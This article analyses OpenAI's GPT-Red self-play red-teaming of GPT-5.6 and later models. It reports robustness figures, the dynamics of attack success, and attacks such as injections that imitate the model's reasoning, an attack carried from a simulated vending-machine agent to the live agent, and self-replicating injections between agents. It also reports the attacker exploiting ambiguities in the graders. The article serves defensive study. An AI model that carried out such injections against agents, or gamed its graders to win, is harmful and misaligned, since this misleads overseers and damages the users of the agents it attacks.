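Validity checks stop the attacker from winning in ways that a real adversary could not. Some are ordinary programs that enforce, for instance, a length limit or the format of a tool's output, and others use language models. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject requests that only seek a translation of harmful material the user has supplied, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

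Even so, attackers learned to exploit the graders. Wallace and colleagues describe a common trick in which the attacker finds an ambiguity in the rules, so that the grader marks a reasonable answer as a violation. Some of the attack success in their training curves may therefore reflect bad grading rather than a weakness in the defender. When OpenAI added GPT-Red results to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in August, it used revised direct-injection tasks with fewer ambiguities and graders that were harder to exploit.

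### Rising and falling attack success

Wallace and colleagues studied the dynamics of self-play in controlled runs, separate from the run that produced GPT-Red. The attacker was an internal model trained to be helpful but not to refuse requests, the defender was a smaller GPT-5-series model, and both learned during the runs. In each task, the defender had to follow a high-priority instruction, such as keeping a code secret, and the attacker wrote a lower-priority message to make the defender fail.

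The attack success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Wallace and colleagues call this pattern healthy and stable, but an attacker cycling through three old strategies would produce the same dips and recoveries.

Some evidence suggests that the strategies were new. Crude attempts to override the developer's instructions appeared early in training. More complex attacks, in which the planted text imitates the defender's reasoning, appeared only later. This evidence comes from reading examples, which could miss a slow return to old strategies among the new ones.

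Stronger evidence of progress is that the defender's average robustness to direct injections outside its training data rose almost steadily during self-play. A defender that only cycled would not keep improving against a fixed set of attacks. The average could still rise, though, if the defender got worse against one kind of attack while improving against several others. Wallace and colleagues also trained defenders against a frozen attacker, with and without practice queries. Robustness rose fastest and ended highest when the attacker learned too.

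### Attackers against stored defenders

Wallace and colleagues also saved versions of both models during training and tested attackers against defenders from earlier and later stages. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every saved defender.

An example shows why this matters for cycling. Suppose there are three kinds of attack, A, B and C. Each attacker can use only one, and each defender resists only the attack it faced most recently.

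| | Defender that resists A | Defender that resists B | Defender that resists C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1, using A | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Attacker 2, using B | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Attacker 3, using C | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Attacker 4, using A again | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

When attackers cycle through the same tricks, their success rises and falls down each column. In GPT-Red's controlled run, success rose almost without interruption, so the attacker was not simply forgetting and relearning the same tricks. A cycle short enough to fit between two saved versions would not show up, but a longer one should.

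The comparison is less informative about the defender. An attacker that remembers A, B and C and tries all three before it submits an attack will beat every defender in the table, even if the defender keeps forgetting one attack as it learns to resist the next. Wallace and colleagues use this test to draw a conclusion only about attackers. The evidence that defenders kept what they had learned comes from the rising average on held-out attacks. Yu and colleagues reported both directions for DACE, though on a much smaller scale.

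All the players in the comparison also came from the same run, on one type of task. In the nine-round Go experiment, new versions of KataGo and its adversary generally beat the other side's old versions too. But a new adversary still beat the final network when the network used a moderate amount of search.

### Several defenders as a remedy for mode collapse

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. When only the attacker was trained, it became good mainly at attacking the defender it had trained against, did worse against others, and was more likely to collapse. Wallace and colleagues found that including many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, made attacks more varied.

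Facing varied defenders gives an attacker a reason to learn more than one attack. Suppose attack A works 90 percent of the time against one defender and 20 percent against another, and attack B does the reverse. If the attacker faces only the first defender, it can always use A and gains nothing by learning B. If it faces both equally often, always using A succeeds 55 percent of the time, while identifying the defender and choosing the better attack succeeds 90 percent of the time. AlphaStar's league also relied on varied opponents, but its players could not practice against an opponent before the match. GPT-Red can, so it can fit its attack to the defender.

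This works only if the defenders have different weaknesses. If one attack succeeded 95 percent of the time against all of them, the attacker would still gain little from learning another.

To see whether the attacker adapted to its opponents, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many transferred poorly, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. Some of the failures could be chance, because an attack that worked once may not work again. The test also measures how attacks varied between defenders, not how varied the attacks on any one defender were. For that, Wallace and colleagues rely on their own reading of GPT-Red's output, which they found very diverse.

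### What GPT-5.6 trained against

The controlled runs differ from the training that produced OpenAI's finished models.

| Training | Attacker | Defender | Which side learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled runs | Internal model trained not to refuse | Smaller GPT-5-series model | Both |
| Nine-defender test | Early GPT-Red | Nine frozen models | Attacker |
| Final GPT-Red run | GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5's weights | Past models, up to GPT-5.5 | Attacker, and possibly some defenders |
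| GPT-5.6 | Finished GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 | Defender |

It is unclear how much the defenders learned in the final GPT-Red run. In describing the general method, Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red and its defenders trained at the same time, but for the final run they mention only "a suite of past defender models", which included OpenAI's most robust models so far. The researchers also mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would stay good at following instructions and using tools.

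According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, the model had finished training before the company used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 therefore took no part in the self-play and never faced an attacker whose weights changed in response to its defences. The evidence of stable dynamics comes from smaller runs on one type of task, and it does not show what would happen if two production models trained against each other for months.

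Over a series of releases, OpenAI's procedure resembles slow alternating training. Starting as early as GPT-5.2, OpenAI trained its models on attacks from weaker predecessors of GPT-Red, and each new attacker then trained against more robust models.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

The table shows how often GPT-5.6 withstood attacks in several of OpenAI's tests.

| Test | Defender success |
|---|---|
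| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 99.95% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red, in a held-out exercise | 96.23% |
| Strongest held-out attacks, and held-out tasks and domains | Above 50%, up to 89% |
| Direct injections that imitate the defender's reasoning | 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Attacks written by people for a 2025 competition | 100%, after correcting one grading error |

Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets out of training, along with all agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands. Good results there mean that the robustness carried over to work GPT-5.6 had not practised under attack. The model remained as capable as before in OpenAI's tests and did not refuse more legitimate requests.

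The first two rows give the share of individual attempts that failed. For indirect injections, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) lists success rates of 3.77 percent against Sol (the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models), 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna (the smallest). OpenAI's headline result for GPT-Red is that it broke GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human attackers. We can't compare that result with the per-attempt rates because it counts a scenario as broken if any attack worked.

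As The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out, a patient attacker can still have a good chance of success when the success rate per attempt is low. If each attempt had an independent 3.77 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 44 percent in 15 attempts and 98 percent in 100.

Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Superalign quotes Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through the screen. Without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would exceed 99 percent within 25 tries, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in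 200 attempts, with or without safeguards.

GPT-5.6 also improved mostly against the kinds of attack GPT-Red had trained on. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks through images. In multi-turn jailbreak tests, OpenAI found Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5, although it describes those results as provisional. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

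### What a freshly trained attacker might find

None of these tests trained a new attacker against a frozen GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could practise on GPT-5.6 before submitting an attack, which made the test harder than replaying old attacks. But GPT-Red's weights were fixed, and GPT-5.6 had trained on its output. The original Go adversary, in a similar position against the repaired KataGo, won no games until its developers trained it further, after which it won most of them.

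OpenAI's earlier models suggest that something similar could happen here. Several had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's forerunners, yet GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier GPT-5-series model, including GPT-5.5. The training helped, since GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release, but it did not fully protect the models against a more heavily trained attacker. Wallace and colleagues also cite Milad Nasr and colleagues (2025), who found that attackers who adapt to a defence get past many defences that had looked strong.

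A freshly trained attacker would therefore probably find a weakness in GPT-5.6, though nobody has published how much training it would need. As with KataGo, the amount of training matters more than whether the attacker eventually wins. OpenAI has the resources to measure it, having used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 29,000 GPU-days, to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on GPT-5.6 across many requests.

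An outside attacker would not need to practise on the real target either. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the live agent, including changing a price and cancelling another customer's order.

GPT-Red has continued to find new attacks. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that on September 25 OpenAI disclosed a class of injections that spread between simulated agents when the agents copied the planted instructions into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against such attacks.

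### Later models and outside tests

OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), robustness to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. The attacks' success rate per attempt therefore fell about 18-fold, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent.

An outside test by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, found a smaller improvement. The test used 1,810 attacks selected from the company's public competitions, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent for Astra, a threefold reduction. Over 15 independent attempts, the GPT-Red figures would give a reduction from 44 to 3 percent, about 14-fold.

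The two reductions are not strictly comparable, because the tests used different scenarios and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. But the larger gain against GPT-Red is what we would expect if some of Astra's robustness were specific to the kind of attacker it had trained against. The outside result also shows that much of the robustness was not specific in this way, although that test used attacks from existing collections rather than an attacker trained to beat Astra.

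OpenAI also used separate attackers to test jailbreaks. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that had generated none of the training data, and Astra refused most of the harmful requests. Astra also did better than earlier models against multi-turn attackers that adapted to its answers and differed considerably from those in training. In that test, the defender fails if even one of the allowed attempts succeeds.

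Robustness did not rise with every later release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted how readily the two GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". This is weak evidence of cycling, since jailbreaks were not GPT-Red's main subject and a model can lose resistance when developers change other parts of its training.

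Other laboratories also train models against attacks. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for resisting malicious inputs. They also cite earlier work on defending Google's Gemini against indirect injections, which they group with methods that used narrower goals and fewer environments. They describe GPT-Red as the largest documented safety training run, but laboratories do not publish all their training, so comparable programmes may exist.
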